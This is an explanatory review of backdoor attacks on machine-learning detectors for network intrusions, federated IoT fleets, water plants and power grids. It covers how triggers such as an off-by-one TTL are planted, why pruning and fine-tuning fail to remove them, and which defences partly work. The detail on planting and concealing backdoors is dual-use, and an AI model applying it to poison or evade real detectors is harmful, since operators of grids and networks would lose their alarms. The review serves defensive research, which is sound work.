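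Some backdoors leave no dormant neurons to remove. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies backdoors planted with correctly labelled poisoned samples in spiking networks, whose neurons send short pulses instead of continuous numbers. Much as Liu and colleagues had done, the researchers pruned the neurons that fired least often on clean inputs first, and stopped when accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The attack success rate did not change in three combinations of dataset and network. In the others it fell by at most 28 points, and the largest drops varied so much between runs that they may be due to chance. The researchers attribute these results to the network learning such a trigger with the same neurons that it uses for clean inputs.

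They did not fine-tune afterwards, because they expected fine-tuning to restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. Where the attacker had prepared for pruning, fine-tuning accounted for most of the drop in attack success, and in face recognition it cut the success rate from 99.8% to zero. So the experiment is evidence against pruning alone, but it did not test fine-pruning.

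Very little of this evidence comes from the kind of data that plants and devices produce. One exception, *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025), tested pruning on classifiers of IoT sensor readings, using standard functions from PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. Pruning lowered accuracy on clean data without weakening the attack. This was the general pruning that engineers use to shrink networks, so it doesn't directly test the rule of removing dormant neurons. But that rule has also failed on network traffic, the data that intrusion detectors analyse.

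## Intrusion detectors on computer and IoT networks

An intrusion detector is a program that labels network traffic as normal or hostile. Most detectors in this research work on flows, which are short summaries of single connections between two machines. A flow records how long the connection lasted, how many packets went each way, how large they were and how much time passed between them. A backdoor makes the detector label hostile traffic as normal whenever that traffic carries the trigger.

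Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested the defences from image recognition on intrusion detectors. They considered a customer who buys a trained detector from a security company that might have planted a backdoor for profit or on behalf of a government. They knew of no earlier test of pruning defences on fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Intrusion detectors commonly use this design.

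### A packet counter that is off by one

The team used two public datasets. UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, has over 2 million flows, including normal traffic and attacks such as worms, exploits and denial of service (flooding a server until it stops responding). CIC-IDS-2017, from a Canadian cybersecurity institute, has more than 2.3 million flows. Its hostile flows include password guessing, web attacks and network scans. On each dataset, the team trained a neural network with five layers of 512 neurons and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote.

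The trigger was in the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter in every internet packet. Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet when it reaches zero, which prevents packets from circulating forever. Packets within one connection normally have the same TTL. In the triggered flows, the first packet's TTL differed by one from the rest.

The detector registers this as a standard deviation slightly above zero. In a flow of ten packets with one off by one, it is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. Only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 varied this way naturally. The trigger is in-distribution because the packets are valid and their values ordinary, so a filter for malformed packets would let it through.

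| Dataset and model | Accuracy on clean flows | Share of attacks caught | Attack success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15, neural network | 98.9% | 82.9% | 99.8% |
| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 99.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS-2017, neural network | 99.8% | 99.2% | 100% |
| CIC-IDS-2017, random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

Accuracy is a crude measure for such detectors. The published error rates imply that only about 3% of the UNSW-NB15 flows are malicious, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 97% accurate.

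### The neural network kept its backdoor

For pruning, Bachl and colleagues used a clean dataset a quarter the size of the training set, far more than most buyers would have. They removed the neurons with the lowest average activation first, and tried this across all layers, in the last layer only, and in the first layer only. None of the three versions removed the backdoor, and pruning too many neurons lowered accuracy on normal data.

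The team then tested three possible explanations for the result, but the backdoor survived each time. They measured how often each neuron was active instead of how strongly. They checked whether the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons at each step. They also reversed the backdoor so that it made normal traffic look hostile, in case the shortage of hostile examples mattered.

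To find out why, they measured how closely each neuron's activation followed the trigger. For neuron *j*, the correlation is

r_j = cov(a_j, t) / (σ(a_j) · σ(t))

where a_j is the activation, *t* is 1 for a flow with the trigger and 0 for one without, cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. If pruning worked as intended, the neurons it removed first would have had high correlations and the later ones low correlations. The team found no such order. Many neurons had values well between 0 and 1, and the team concluded that most neurons served both normal traffic and the backdoor.

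That conclusion is probably right, but the in-between values alone don't prove it. Suppose half the flows carry the trigger, and a neuron has an activation of 0 on all clean flows, 2 on half of the triggered ones and 6 on the rest. This neuron responds only to the trigger, yet its correlation with the trigger is about 0.82. The missing order is stronger evidence because it shows directly that low activity on clean traffic was a poor guide to which neurons the backdoor used.

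Fine-tuning did no better. It eventually lowered the attack success rate a little, but only after using more computation than training a new network from scratch. Fine-tuning probably had little effect because clean traffic contains almost no flows with a varying TTL, and so almost no examples that contradict the backdoor.

The team also combined fine-tuning with many pruning strategies. After a single pass through the data, only removing a certain fraction of the first layer had a noticeable effect, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They attributed this to the simplicity of the trigger, which changes only a few closely related inputs, and did not consider fine-pruning reliable for intrusion detectors.

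They had more success in finding the backdoor than in removing it. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's output changes with one input feature. For feature *i* and value *w*, it gives

PDP_i(w) = average of f(x with x_i set to w)

over all flows *x* in a dataset, where *f* is the model's estimate that the flow is hostile. For the CIC-IDS-2017 network, the curve for the TTL's standard deviation had a deep notch at certain low values. An expert would expect this feature to make hardly any difference, so the notch is suspicious.

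It isn't proof, though. The average TTL also strongly influenced the models, because hostile and normal traffic happened to have different TTL values in the datasets. An attacker could exploit either weakness. Bachl and colleagues therefore advise against giving a detector every available feature, since this backdoor would have been impossible without the TTL features. A buyer with a choice of suppliers can also reject a suspicious model.

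### Cutting unused leaves from a random forest

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a flow, such as whether it lasted longer than two seconds, and each route through the questions ends in a leaf that holds the answer. Bachl and colleagues designed a pruning method for random forests. They ran clean flows through the trees, counted how many ended in each leaf, and removed the least used leaves first. The idea is the same as with dormant neurons, but a leaf is easier to isolate because each flow ends in exactly one leaf per tree, whereas in a neural network it activates many neurons at once.

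One refinement was to prune only leaves that label traffic "normal", since an attacker wants hostile traffic to pass. Another was to prune the leaf nearest the top of the tree when several were used equally rarely, because a planted rule probably needs fewer tests than a genuine one.

On UNSW-NB15, pruning cut the attack success rate almost to zero. Accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves removed, and the method worked with only 1% of the clean set. On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of the attack remained. The team attributes this to 965 ordinary flows with a varying TTL, which can end in the same leaves as the triggered flows and so make those leaves look useful. One refinement, sparing the "hostile" leaves, helped greatly on UNSW-NB15 but not at all on CIC-IDS-2017.

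So the method depends on the trigger being almost absent from clean traffic, and even 965 flows in 2.3 million were apparently enough to weaken it. However, it takes little computation, because the owner runs a set of clean flows through the trees only once, and the smaller forest that remains suits a small device. Bachl and colleagues recommend that anyone who supplies a forest also supply clean validation data. The buyer would still have to trust that data, since a supplier who planted the backdoor could plant triggered flows there too.

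### The shortage of trustworthy traffic

Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that trustworthy data is harder to get in security than in image recognition. Almost anyone can check that a picture labelled "dog" shows a dog, but checking a record of network traffic takes time and expertise. They describe three other obstacles. Many security models are random forests or similar collections of decision trees, which have no neurons to prune. Most have only two labels, "normal" and "hostile", so methods such as Neural Cleanse, which look for the one label among many that is unusually easy to reach, don't readily apply. Vendors also tolerate very few false alarms, because each one disrupts a customer's work.

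Selective amnesia repairs a backdoored network by training it on random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaching it the task again with clean data. Tests on a detector for the Neris botnet (a network of hijacked computers) measured how much clean data this repair needs. A clean set 1% the size of the training data did not prevent the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to about 30%. Even 10% did not stop the attack completely.

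Their own defence needs the training data but not a clean dataset. It covers attacks in which the poisoned records are normal traffic with correct labels. The defender picks the few features that most affect the model's decision (4 out of about 1,100 for network traffic) and groups the records labelled "normal" by similarity in those features. Poisoned records have similar trigger values, so they tend to fall into the same small groups. The defender then trains a model on the largest group and the hostile records, measures its error on each remaining group, adds the groups with the lowest error, and repeats. Poisoned groups fit badly with clean ones, so they are left until last.

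When the defender stopped after accepting 80% of the groups and discarded the rest, attack success was at most 6.45% in the botnet tests with the more effective of the two trigger types. Some discarded records were legitimate, so the models lost some performance. Keeping the rejected records but replacing their most important values with values from clean records reduced that loss but allowed attack success rates of up to 11%.

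Some experiments had over 1,000 groups, so training a separate model for each would have taken too much computation. The team instead added 5% of the groups at a time and reached 80% of them in about 16 rounds of training. Security models are often small enough for a company to run this training on its own servers, but a camera or a meter has neither the training data nor the computing capacity.

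### Finding the trigger before pruning

The failures in Vienna came from choosing which neurons to prune by how inactive they were on clean traffic. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) choose them by how they react to a suspected trigger. They found that the trigger search from Neural Cleanse did not work on traffic data without major changes, so they test one feature at a time.

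For each feature, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the detector classify most hostile flows as normal. It tries adding a fixed amount, overwriting the value, and copying values from normal flows. This is not enough to identify a backdoor, because models without one are also sensitive to some features. In one test, the real trigger feature, the rate of returning packets, ranked only 21st.

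The team therefore trains a second network of the same design on a small set of trusted data and runs the same search on both. Features on which the two networks differ most get the highest scores. The rate of returning packets, which the backdoor used, now ranked first. When the backdoor instead used the total time between returning packets, that feature ranked second with a score of 0.889. A feature the backdoor did not use ranked first with 0.914, so an analyst who examined only the top result would have picked the wrong feature.

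After finding a candidate trigger, the defender prunes the neurons that react to it until the attack success rate is low enough, much as in Neural Cleanse, and then fine-tunes the network. Spelter and colleagues cite earlier work on detectors that analyse individual packets, in which recovery rates on triggered inputs reached 99% when the defender had correctly identified the trigger.

So a backdoored intrusion detector may be repairable if the defender can find the trigger. This is consistent with the result of Bachl and colleagues, whose pruning rules did not use the trigger. However, a trigger spread thinly over many features would be harder to find by changing one feature at a time. Spelter and colleagues planted working backdoors by altering only 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000, and features based on timing were the most vulnerable.

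The search covers more than 80 features in three ways on two networks, which takes about 480 runs, each testing many values. The operator can do these runs in parallel on a server before sending the repaired network to the devices.

### Following active paths

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also starts from the input features but needs neither a trusted reference network nor clean data. The method relies on an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero, so for any one input, some neurons are inactive and contribute nothing. An active path is a chain of weights that connects an input feature to the output through neurons that are active for that input.

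Along the active paths the network only multiplies and adds, so for that one input its output is a simple weighted sum of the features. Take a network with two features and two hidden neurons:

A = max(0, 2x_1 − x_2)

B = max(0, −x_1 + x_2)

output = 0.5A + 4B

For x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 1, A is 5 and B is 0. All paths through B are inactive, and what remains is

output = 0.5 · (2x_1 − x_2) = x_1 − 0.5x_2

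The slopes are 1 and −0.5. The contribution of a feature is its slope times its value:

φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij

for feature *j* of input *i*, with β as the slope. Here the contributions are 3 and −0.5, and they add up to the output of 2.5. For a different input, B might be active and the slopes would change.

The defender calculates these contributions for all flows that the detector labels normal. A clustering program then groups flows with similar contributions. The defender assumes that triggered flows pass mainly because of the trigger and so form their own group. For each feature, the defender takes the average contribution in a group, subtracts the average in the largest group, and squares the difference. The defender then inspects the features with the largest results.

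If a person decides that such a feature is a trigger, the program finds paths that the suspect group uses more than 50 times. On those paths, it sets the weights between the trigger feature and the first hidden layer to zero. It leaves the rest of the network unchanged and does no retraining.

The team tested this on about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company. Around 3% of the flows were hostile. The detector had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The poisoning rate was 1%. Following Bachl and colleagues, they used the TTL.

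In the first experiment, the trigger was a maximum TTL of 66 in a flow, while the clean data had only values from 62 to 64. The clustering produced two main groups. All 3,233 flows in the smaller group had the value 66, but only three flows in the larger group did. The groups differed most in maximum TTL.

The second trigger combined a maximum TTL of 66 with a minimum TTL of 61. The separation was less clean. The smaller group was made up of 3,143 triggered flows, but the other 430, or 12% of the triggered total, were grouped with the normal flows. The two TTL features still stood out.

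| Share of flows labelled correctly | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature: hostile, no trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| One feature: hostile, with trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| One feature: normal, no trigger | 99.48% | 99.50% |
| Two features: hostile, no trigger | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features: hostile, with trigger | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Two features: normal, no trigger | 99.57% | 99.71% |

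After the repair, the detector caught hostile flows about equally well with and without the trigger. The percentages are consistent with a test sample of about 10,000 flows, only 231 of them hostile, so each hostile flow changes the detection rate by 0.43 percentage points. The small changes on clean traffic therefore mean little, but the jump from 0% or 5% to about 90% on traffic with the trigger is far too large to be due to chance.

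The test was also easy because a maximum TTL of 66 never occurred in the clean data, so a simple count of TTL values would have shown something odd in 1% of the records. The contributions add evidence that the network relies on this value.

The method requires data that contain the trigger (1% of the flows was enough here), which somebody who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. Someone who knows computer networks must also judge the result, because the method can't distinguish a backdoor from a model that has overfitted to an accidental pattern. Høyheim and colleagues planted both backdoors themselves, used one synthetic dataset and did not compare their method with others. They suspect that triggers spread over more features would be harder to find, because individual features contributed less in the second experiment.

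The clustering is best run on a workstation or server. In its standard form, the step that simplifies the data beforehand compares every flow with every other one. For the roughly 42,000 flows in the first experiment, this produces about 1.75 billion numbers, which take up 14 gigabytes in a common format. The repaired detector is much smaller, with 10,500 weights that take up about 42 kilobytes, and it needs no extra computing in use. Høyheim and colleagues also suggest leaving the backdoor in place and raising an alert when a flow shows the suspicious contributions. Because the network is so small, a modest device should be able to calculate these contributions for one flow.

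### Asking a person to label the groups

Data from IoT devices often comes from places where an attacker could tamper with it. *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes LABOR, a method for cleaning such data before anyone relies on a model trained with it. The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data and separately clusters the same data without the labels. A person then inspects fewer than 20 samples from each cluster and names the cluster. LABOR removes any sample whose cluster name differs from the classifier's prediction.

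The reasoning is that an attacker who changes labels can mislead the classifier but not a program that ignores labels. A few samples per cluster are enough because the majority decides. If each sample has a probability *p* of belonging to the cluster's main class, the chance of naming the cluster correctly from *n* samples is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k above n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. With *p* = 0.8 and 15 samples, P is 99.6%.

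On CIC-IDS-2017, LABOR reduced the attack success rate from 85.64% to 6.14%, and accuracy fell only from 95.36% to 94.96%. LABOR removed 37,835 records, but the team had poisoned only 21,630, so at least 16,205 of the removed records were clean.

Even so, that total is surprisingly low. The clustering was wrong for about 10% of records and the classifier for under 5%, so the two should have disagreed on at least 5% of the dataset's 2.8 million records, or 140,000. The team may have run the check on only part of the data, but the published figures are hard to reconcile.

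The human part is also harder for traffic than for pictures, because a volunteer can recognise an aeroplane, but each record in this dataset consists of 79 numbers. LABOR fails if the poisoned samples have correct labels, the case Severi and colleagues address, so a defender might need both methods. LABOR also requires the complete training data and a second round of training, and Luo and colleagues ran their experiments on desktop graphics cards. A small device could run the resulting model but could not do the cleaning.

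### Sharing the work between device and server

*A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDefend, an earlier design that runs part of the check on the device itself. The device looks for inputs that contain a trigger. If it finds any, a more powerful server nearby reconstructs the trigger and repairs the model.

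The device blends each new picture with 100 clean ones and runs all the blends through the network. An honest network gives varied answers, because the blends show different things. If a trigger is present, it tends to force the same answer every time. The device measures the variety as entropy:

H = −(1/N) · Σ_i Σ_j y_ij · log2(y_ij)

where N is the number of blends and y_ij is the probability that the network gives to class *j* for blend *i*. An unusually low value marks the picture as suspicious. This check needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on a sealed model.

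In tests on four image collections, the check wrongly flagged at most 1.6% of clean pictures and missed at most 1.2% of triggered ones. The server's repair then reduced attack success from 100% to between 1.7% and 3.5% and lowered accuracy by at most about one point. In the team's comparison on small colour photographs, attack success was 2.53% after CoDefend and 12.8% after fine-pruning. CoDefend's accuracy after the repair was 87.18%, well above fine-pruning's 79.7%, though the comparison lists CoDefend's pre-repair figure of 88.27%.

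Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the blending check as light enough for devices with limited resources, but they timed it on a desktop computer with a 3.2 GHz processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, where it took up to 90 seconds for 1,000 pictures, or 90 milliseconds each. The check is slow mainly because it runs the network 100 times for every input. A device that normally needs 10 milliseconds per picture would need one second, which may be acceptable for occasional spot checks but not for a camera that has to react immediately.

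The check may not carry over to intrusion detection either, because averaging two network flows can produce a protocol number that doesn't exist, while a blend of two photographs is still recognizable as an image. Even on images, it has trouble with subtler triggers. When Luo and colleagues tried the same blending method against a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, 83.67% of the attack remained, compared with 10.13% after LABOR.

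### Models that many devices train together

Many IoT devices hold data that their owners don't want to send anywhere. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a server. The server combines them, typically as an average weighted by the amount of data:

w = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k are the weights from device *k*, n_k is the number of its samples and *n* is the total. The server sends the result back and the next round begins. One hijacked device can try to plant a backdoor in the model that all of them use, and the server can't inspect the data behind an update.

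Defences for such industrial devices go back several years. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Attack by Federated Filters for Industrial IoT Applications*, Hou, Gao and colleagues proposed filters that recognise triggered inputs and make the data usable again. *A Stability-Enhanced Dynamic Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning for IIoT* addresses a problem specific to such fleets. Uncompromised devices hold different data and therefore produce different updates, so an unusual update may not be malicious.

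In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) report the most careful test on intrusion detectors. They simulated ten devices, up to two of them malicious in the main tests, on three traffic datasets, one of which contains IoT traffic. They compared plain averaging of the devices' updates with defences that give the server a small set of trusted data. In FLTrust, an established defence of this kind, the server trains on the trusted data and gives more weight to device updates that point in a similar direction to its own.

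Their own defence, RepGuard, examines neuron activations. The server runs its trusted data through each device's model and through a reference model, then calculates a trust score:

s_i = w_r · cos(φ_i, φ_0) + w_l · sim(z_i, z_0) + w_a · acc_i

The first term compares the average activations in the second-to-last layer, the second compares the outputs, and the third is the device's accuracy on the trusted data. The three weights add up to 1. When at most two of the ten devices are malicious, the server keeps the six with the highest scores. Here are the attack success rates for a strong trigger, one that changes the traffic features a lot.

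| Dataset | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 95% | 93% | 97% |
| NF-ToN-IoT (IoT traffic) | 33% | about 100% | about 100% |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 99.9% | 58.6% | 57.0% |

On the IoT traffic, the defences appear to have made the backdoor more effective. Tusar and Sazid explain that plain averaging produced such a poor detector that it did not learn the trigger properly either. The defended detectors learned both the detection task and the backdoor better.

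The defences helped against weak triggers. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a trigger of magnitude 0.5 succeeded 40% of the time without a defence, 23% with FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At magnitude 2 and above, the success rate was close to 100% in all three cases. An attacker therefore needs a larger trigger to succeed despite the defences, and larger triggers are easier to detect.

Knowing the trigger mattered much more than comparing activations. When the researchers gave RepGuard the exact trigger for testing, attack success fell from 49% to 12%. No real defender has this information, and Tusar and Sazid argue that many earlier successes depended on it. The results also varied a lot between runs. After three runs, RepGuard's strongest variant seemed clearly better than FLTrust on one dataset, but after six the difference was no longer statistically significant.

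Results on images can be much better. In *Defending the Edge* (2025), FLTrust reduced average attack success from 92.8% to 11.0% on small photographs, with the data spread evenly across devices. The traffic tests gave each device a different mix of data, which makes honest updates harder to recognise. The triggers and models also differ, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributes, but the image results can't be assumed to hold on a fleet of routers.

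The server does almost all of the extra computation. Only one of the 17 defences in the benchmark *BackFed* (2025) runs on the device. RepGuard added 8 to 10 seconds of server time to about 230 seconds of training on the devices, or less than 4%. Other checks need more computation. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) reports that one rival method took 4,528 seconds to train its detector, though only 0.064 seconds to apply it, and that two others ran out of memory with 20 devices.

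Another approach is to have each device prove that it ran the genuine training program. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) used three Raspberry Pi 5 boards as devices, so computers of that size can take part, but they are much more powerful than the chip in a typical sensor. The proof also doesn't help if an attacker feeds false data to the genuine program.

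### Shrinking a model is not a security check

Manufacturers routinely prune models to fit them on small devices, which saves memory and energy. A pruning program typically removes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least, and an engineer then checks that accuracy is still acceptable. Because neither step involves the backdoor's trigger, this kind of pruning should not be counted as a defence.

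Pruning the smallest weights may even miss the backdoor. A trigger has to override everything else that marks a flow as hostile, and Høyheim and colleagues observed that triggers in data of this kind produce abnormally strong paths through the neural network, which removing weak connections would leave intact. This fits the failure of standard pruning on IoT sensor readings. For jointly trained models, *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems* lists network pruning among the countermeasures that did not adequately stop the attack.

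A manufacturer who wants both benefits has to treat them as separate jobs. It should search for a backdoor on a server, using the full-size model and as much of the original data as possible. It must then test the shrunken version with any trigger the search found, because pruning changes the network again.

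## Fault and anomaly detectors in power grids and water plants

An intrusion detector monitors the traffic between machines, but an attacker who already controls a pump can do damage with traffic that looks ordinary. Power grids and water plants therefore also use models that monitor physical readings such as water levels, flows, voltages and pump states. Operators and automatic safety routines rely on these models for warnings, though the models don't open valves or switch lines themselves.

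A backdoor in a fault or anomaly detector lets an attacker tamper with its alarms. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe several possible effects. The model can label a real fault as normal operation, so the fault continues and may spread. It can raise false alarms, which waste the crews' time and may lead operators to ignore its alarms. A model that also locates faults can report the wrong location. An attacker who silences an alarm still needs a fault or a second attack on the equipment to cause physical damage.

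### How a reconstruction-based detector works

Plants have few recorded attacks to use as training data, so many detectors are trained only on normal operation. A reconstruction-based detector usually contains an autoencoder, a neural network that has as many outputs as inputs and narrower layers in between. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs reproduce the inputs. The middle layers are too narrow to copy every reading separately, so the network must use relationships between readings, for instance that a running pump produces a flow.

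In use, the detector compares each reading x_i with its reconstruction x̂_i and averages the squared differences over all *n* readings:

error = (1/n) · Σ (x̂_i − x_i)²

The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose a small plant has one tank and two pumps that never run at the same time. Sensor readings range from 0 to 1, a running pump counts as 1, and the threshold is 0.01. Each cell gives the reading, then the reconstruction.

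| Situation | Tank level | Flow | Pump A | Pump B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.72 | 1 / 0.97 | 0 / 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| Pump A runs, but little water flows | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 1 / 0.80 | 0 / 0.10 | 0.053 |
| Same fault with trigger, backdoored detector | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 1 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.96 | 0.001 |

In the second row, the network reconstructs the higher flow of a running pump, so its error is large and the alarm sounds. In the third row, the attacker falsely reports that pump B is running too. A detector without the backdoor would probably produce an even larger error, because its training data included no rows with both pumps on. The backdoored detector trained on many such rows and learned to reproduce them accurately whatever the sensors showed. Its error therefore stays below the threshold, and the fault raises no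 alarm.

### A backdoor in a water network's alarm

In *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors of this kind in an autoencoder. They used BATADAL, a public dataset based on a real medium-sized water network with 7 tanks, 11 pumps and 5 valves. Each row holds 43 readings from one moment. The training set has 48,107 rows of normal operation, and the test sets contain 14 attacks, some of which make tanks overflow or run empty.

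In the more effective versions, the trigger was a combination of twelve reported pump and valve states that never occurs in normal operation. The attacker doesn't need to predict what the sensors will show during the later attack, as the earlier triggerless poisoning by Kravchik and colleagues required. When Walita and colleagues tested that earlier method on data from a water-treatment testbed in Singapore, detectors poisoned to hide one attack still raised the alarm for a different one in 16 of 42 combinations.

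They measured success by the fall in recall, the share of attack rows that the detector flags:

recall = flagged attack rows / all attack rows

The table shows some of the 14 attacks and the average over all of them. The last column is for the most effective version of the backdoor.

| Attack in the dataset | Recall, honest detector | Recall, backdoored detector with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
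| B13 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| B8 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| B6 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| B10 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The backdoor hid B1 and B13 almost completely but had little effect on the detection of B6. It also hid every row of B10, but this is less impressive because the detector without the backdoor already missed two thirds of those rows.

The average of 0.19 is also a best case, since the team reported the best result it observed for each attack. A separate test used attack rows of which the honest detector had flagged 99.9%. The team's best model reduced recall to 0.30, but recall averaged 0.52 across ten training runs with different random seeds.

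The detector also got worse without the trigger. On the original test data, its recall fell from 0.597 to 0.465. Its accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 91.9%, because nearly nine in ten test rows show normal operation. This general weakening probably explains part of the fall to 0.19. An owner who tests the model on known attacks could notice the loss, but only with a clean model or an agreed recall target for comparison.

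The poisoning rates were 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, but higher rates did not always make the attack stronger. The most effective version worked best at 5%, or about 2,400 rows. Which data the attacker could falsify during the attack mattered more than the poisoning rate. An attacker who could alter only the pump and valve states reported by a single controller reduced average recall only slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52. Preventing one hijacked controller from altering data from the others would therefore have removed most of this attack's effect.

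Walita and colleagues tested neither pruning nor activation monitoring. They expected fine-pruning to work badly because each input and output neuron corresponds to one reading, so the defender can prune only the inner layers. Those layers compress the data and then reconstruct it, and removing neurons there could spoil the reconstruction. This is plausible, since a deliberately narrow layer has little of the spare capacity that fine-pruning relies on. But they could easily have measured this, and without a measurement it is unclear how many neurons the detector could lose.

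Activation clustering groups training samples by the activations they produce in the network. The defender splits each class into two groups, decides which group looks poisoned, removes it and retrains the network. In an image classifier, the clean samples in a class such as "stop sign" show the same kind of object. But a water plant's anomaly detector trained only on normal operation has a single class, which may include daytime pumping, night-time refilling and maintenance. The two groups could reflect these modes of operation instead of a backdoor.

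### Fault detection in a simulated power grid

Jean and Kuniyilh attacked a model that labels faults in a power distribution grid. They used simulated data from the IEEE 123-bus test feeder, a standard model of a 4.16-kilovolt network. (A bus is a point where lines and equipment connect.) The data covered normal operation and faults at every bus in turn, with voltages that were too high or too low.

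The model has two encoders, networks that turn their input into a list of numbers. One encodes a snapshot of the grid as *u*, and the other encodes each written description of a possible state as v_k. The model picks the description whose list is most similar to the snapshot's:

answer = the description *k* with the largest sim(u, v_k)

The text encoder is the pretrained one from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. Training moves the encodings of matching snapshots and descriptions closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

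An additional network generated the trigger, a small change to the grid data that was adapted to each input and so had no fixed pattern. In the main experiment, the poisoned samples came from normal operation and kept their correct label, so a check for wrong labels would not have found them. After training, the model tended to label faults with the trigger as normal operation.

On clean data, the honest model had an accuracy of 87% and the backdoored one 84%. Jean and Kuniyilh conclude that the attack works even at a poisoning rate of 10%, the lowest they tested. They show its effect as a fall in the F1 score for each type of fault. This score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

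F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The scores fell further as the poisoning rate rose. The paper does not report an attack success rate, so its result is hard to compare with the others. It also does not separately report how often the trigger makes the model name a wrong location, although this is one of the dangers it describes.

Whether an attacker could realistically poison 10% of the training data depends on who the attacker is. If the data covers a year, someone using a hacked sensor would have to falsify its readings for more than five weeks, while operators and maintenance crews use the same readings. This is easier with detectors that continue to learn in service, because the attacker could falsify much of the data from a short retraining period. A supplier or an insider with access to the data file can alter a tenth of it in minutes.

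In this experiment, though, the attacker's main obstacle is probably access to the detector's training rather than the poisoning rate. The network that generates the trigger is trained together with the detector, so the attacker has to take part in the training or receive feedback from it. That fits a malicious supplier much better than an outsider with one hacked sensor. A low poisoning rate would matter more to an outsider, but the study has no results below 10%.

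Jean and Kuniyilh tested no defence. They list trigger detection and monitoring during operation as future work.

### False measurements, poor power quality and dishonest meters

Some detectors look for false data instead of faults. A line current differential relay, for example, protects a transmission line by comparing the current at its two ends. If the currents differ too much, electricity is escaping through a fault, and the relay disconnects the line. The measurement from the far end arrives over a communications link, so an attacker may be able to falsify it. Researchers have trained neural networks to recognise these false measurements before the relay acts on them.

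In 2025, Saber and colleagues published MITA, a backdoor attack on false-data detectors in grid protection systems. They described it as model-independent, meaning that it doesn't depend on one type of network. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, cite MITA as evidence that backdoors threaten smart grids as well as robots. They don't report how much it reduces detection or mention any test of pruning or activation monitoring against it, so MITA adds little evidence for or against either defence.

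The numbers are firmer for models that classify power-quality disturbances, such as brief voltage drops, flicker and distorted waveforms. In *Trojan Attack and Defense for Deep Learning based Power Quality Disturbances Classification*, Khan, Nabil and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in several types of network that distinguish 17 classes, including normal power. The trigger was a faint signal hidden among the frequencies of the waveform. The attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on average, with little loss of accuracy on clean data.

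Khan and colleagues also built a defence that looks for distortions a backdoor causes in the boundaries between classes. It does this using small changes that push many different inputs towards the same class, similar to the trigger search in Neural Cleanse. It does not use pruning or activation monitoring. A grid operator could use such a check before accepting a model, although the defence recognised infected models in only 14 of 17 class scenarios.

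Electricity companies use similar models to find customers who report false meter readings to lower their bills. *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid*, by Bondok, Badr and colleagues, considers detectors trained by federated learning, where a dishonest participant can plant a backdoor by training on specially prepared low-consumption data. The paper's defences use the median to choose among the participants' models and make the final model unlearn the backdoor. These methods select or change whole models, so they provide little evidence about whether pruning suspect neurons would work.

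### Hiding an attack without a backdoor

An attacker can also suppress an alarm without tampering with the detector's training. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that alter sensor data while the detector is running. On WADI, a dataset from a real water-distribution testbed, altering the readings of 4 of 82 sensors reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. The researchers also carried out their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed.

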